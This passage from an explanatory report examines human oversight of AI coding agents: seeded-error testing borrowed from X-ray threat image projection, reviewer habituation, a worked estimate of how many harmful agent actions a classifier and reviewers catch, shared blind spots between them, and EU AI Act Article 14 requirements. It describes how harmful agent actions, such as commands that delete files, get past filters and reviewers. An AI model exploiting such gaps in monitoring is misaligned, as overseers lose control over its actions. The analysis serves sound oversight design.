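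Some projected threats are easy to spot because they look artificial. For *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 officers searched a set of images that included 600 from an airport's own system. About one in six had a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray, and badly aligned threats were easier to spot. The effect was small, however, and the researchers estimate that without these flaws the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%.

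Officers may also recognise images they have seen before. Over the four years, the average score rose until many officers were close to the maximum, and by the end telling them apart took about twice as many projected threats. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%. They also warn that an officer who learns the software did not add a threat may wrongly conclude the bag is safe. Their data came from one airport and did not include false alarms, so an officer could have scored well partly by suspecting too many bags.

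For AI output, the choice of errors matters even more. In the programming experiment, a reviewer tested only on the billing task would have seemed about nine times as good as one tested only on the hardest task. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends a large library of threats that represents what officers have to find. An organisation could build its library from past incidents, but should include errors that came to light only after they caused damage, because a library of errors that reviewers had already caught would be too easy.

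Seeding also makes errors more common in the queue. If one real action in 1,000 is wrong and the organisation plants an error in one action in 50, reviewers see errors about 20 times as often, which should help them catch the real ones. The measured detection rate therefore applies only while the seeding continues.

### Looking for habituation in reviewers' comments

Seeded errors take effort to prepare, so a program that detected careless review from reviewers' existing comments would be convenient. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tried this approach on the same 11,429 reviews of agent-written code as *Habituation at the Gate*. Approvals again rose with experience, but this does not independently confirm the earlier finding because the data are the same.

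The researchers expected comments to become vaguer or more repetitive before approvals rose. They measured how varied the vocabulary was, how unpredictable the words were, how many references the comments made to specific code, and whether they asked a question or proposed a change. None of the four measures declined steadily with experience. For example, 73% of comments asked or proposed something in the first tenth of reviewers' experience and 71% in the last tenth. The average comment length stayed between 16 and 20 words.

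The researchers did find a change with a different method, which converted each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Reviewers' later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than a random shuffle would produce. A small model then used these numbers to predict whether five consecutive comments came from the later half of a reviewer's history. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 55% for always answering "later". Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false ones, was 0.74, compared with 0.71 for always answering "later".

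Yu, Liu and Zhang call this a usable way to monitor habituation, but the model learned to recognise later comments, which aren't necessarily careless. A reviewer who moved from one part of a project to another would also write different comments. Like the earlier study, this one had no data on defects. Approval also tended to change before the technical detail of comments did, so the text offered little early warning. A change in a reviewer's comments might be a reason to seed more errors in their queue, but it cannot show what they miss.

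### How many errors the whole chain catches

Reviewers' measured detection rate covers only one stage of oversight. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 50 are harmful. A filter with the published error rates for Claude Code's auto mode flags an average of 41.5 harmful actions and 40 harmless ones, and sends them all to reviewers. The reviewers catch 75.8% of the harmful actions they see, as people did with the consent ledger. They also check a random 2% of the unflagged actions before release and catch the same share of the harmful ones in that sample.

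The reviewer catches about 31.5 harmful actions in the flagged queue (41.5 × 0.758). The filter missed another 8.5, and the reviewer catches about 0.1 of those through the sample (8.5 × 0.02 × 0.758). The whole chain therefore catches about 32 of the 50 harmful actions, or 63%. Of the other 18, the reviewer saw and approved about ten, and nobody looked at the remaining eight.

The table shows what would happen if the organisation improved one part of the chain. As before, each review takes 30 seconds.

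| Change | Harmful actions caught, out of 50 | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 2.3 hours |
| Sample 20% of unflagged actions | 32.7 | 17.2 hours |
| Filter flags 46.5 harmful actions | 35.3 | 2.4 hours |
| Reviewer catches 85.8% | 35.8 | 2.3 hours |

The 2% sample takes up more than two-thirds of the reviewing time in the first row and catches about one harmful action in every eight batches of 10,000. At the ledger's false alarm rate of 14%, reviewers would also refuse about 28 sound actions per batch. The sample is meant to show how much the filter misses, but it does this slowly. An organisation that wants to catch more errors should spend the time on the flagged queue or on a better filter.

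### Why the stages may not fail independently

The calculation assumes that actions that get past the filter are no harder for people to recognise than any others. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, people refused 15% of the dangerous commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, which suggests that the ones it misses are also harder for people to spot. If the same ratio applied here, the sample would add only about a third as many catches as calculated.

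One likely reason is that the filter and the reviewer rely on the same evidence. If a command's name doesn't show what it will delete, both may approve it. The reviewer may also look less closely at an action because the filter has passed it. A faulty model update can weaken both at once by producing unfamiliar errors that the filter misses and so many flags that the reviewer has to rush. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, one working group described human oversight as the last layer of protection and highly interdependent with the others.

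Shared blind spots also limit the value of a second reviewer. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, recommends this "four-eyes" arrangement for critical decisions. If two reviewers each catch 75.8% of harmful actions and fail independently, together they catch 94%. But if 15% of harmful actions look innocent to anyone who sees the display, the pair would catch only 84%, even if each reviewer still caught 75.8% overall. In the example above, the second reviewer would then add about three catches instead of eight.

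The EDPS paper distinguishes between having a second person review the first person's decision and having two people judge separately. Judging separately prevents one reviewer from swaying the other, but two reviewers who rely on the same display will both miss what it leaves out. To catch those omissions, the second reviewer needs different evidence, such as a record of the files a command changed in a trial run.

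An organisation can measure the whole chain, without assuming its stages are independent, by seeding errors ahead of the filter. If the chain stops 63 of 100 seeded errors, its detection rate for errors of that kind is between about 53% and 72%, with 95% confidence. The log would also show whether the filter or a person missed each of the other 37.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in recruitment and credit scoring. Many coding agents fall outside that class. The EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, and the first now apply from December 2027.

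Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on that output, which the article calls automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

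The Act requires oversight to be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, but specifies little about technical design, according to a legal talk in the report by Langer and colleagues. Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work.

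A requirement that human checkers be aware of automation bias is modest. Participants in the programming experiment knew that the automatic checks covered only basic functionality, but still missed 61% of the silent defects.

### Measurements that could show compliance

The EDPS paper is the more useful guide to testing, although it expressly offers no legal interpretation. It recommends regular external audits of how much people rely on the system's output, whether they see that output before forming their own view, and whether they have enough time and information to intervene. It also suggests awareness checkpoints, which are short tasks or simulated faults that test whether the overseer is paying attention, and gives threat-image projection as an example.

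The table matches three of Article 14's requirements with the measurements in this section and the previous one. The matches are inferred, since neither the Act nor the EDPS prescribes these tests.

| Requirement | Stronger evidence | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of automation bias | Detection rate when the system confidently recommends a wrong answer | Attendance at training, reviewers' confidence |
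| Ability to override an output | Seeded errors that reviewers refuse, with proof that the refusal took effect | A "reject" button on the screen |
| Ability to stop the system safely | Timed drills that record how many further actions occur and what state the system is left in | A stop procedure in the manual |

How often people agree with a system is weak evidence of whether they check its output. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Like the 93% approval rate for Claude Code, that figure does not show whether anyone is checking. Testing whether officers catch deliberately wrong risk scores would help to show this, provided that the test used invented cases and could never affect a real person's protection.

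An auditor can check a random sample of past decisions to see how many errors got through. But the EDPS points out that this comes too late for anyone already harmed and does nothing for people whose cases were not sampled. Samples should therefore include enough cases from each affected group to show whether reviewers miss more errors in some groups than in others.

None of these results has an official pass mark. The EDPS says standard ways to measure oversight are urgently needed, and participants in the seminar that Langer and colleagues describe also called for technical standards. Until those exist, an organisation has to justify its own threshold, ideally before it sees the results. A company that screens job applicants might require its reviewers to catch 80% of seeded wrongful rejections. With 100 seeded cases, they would have to catch at least 88 for the 95% interval to lie entirely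 above 80%.
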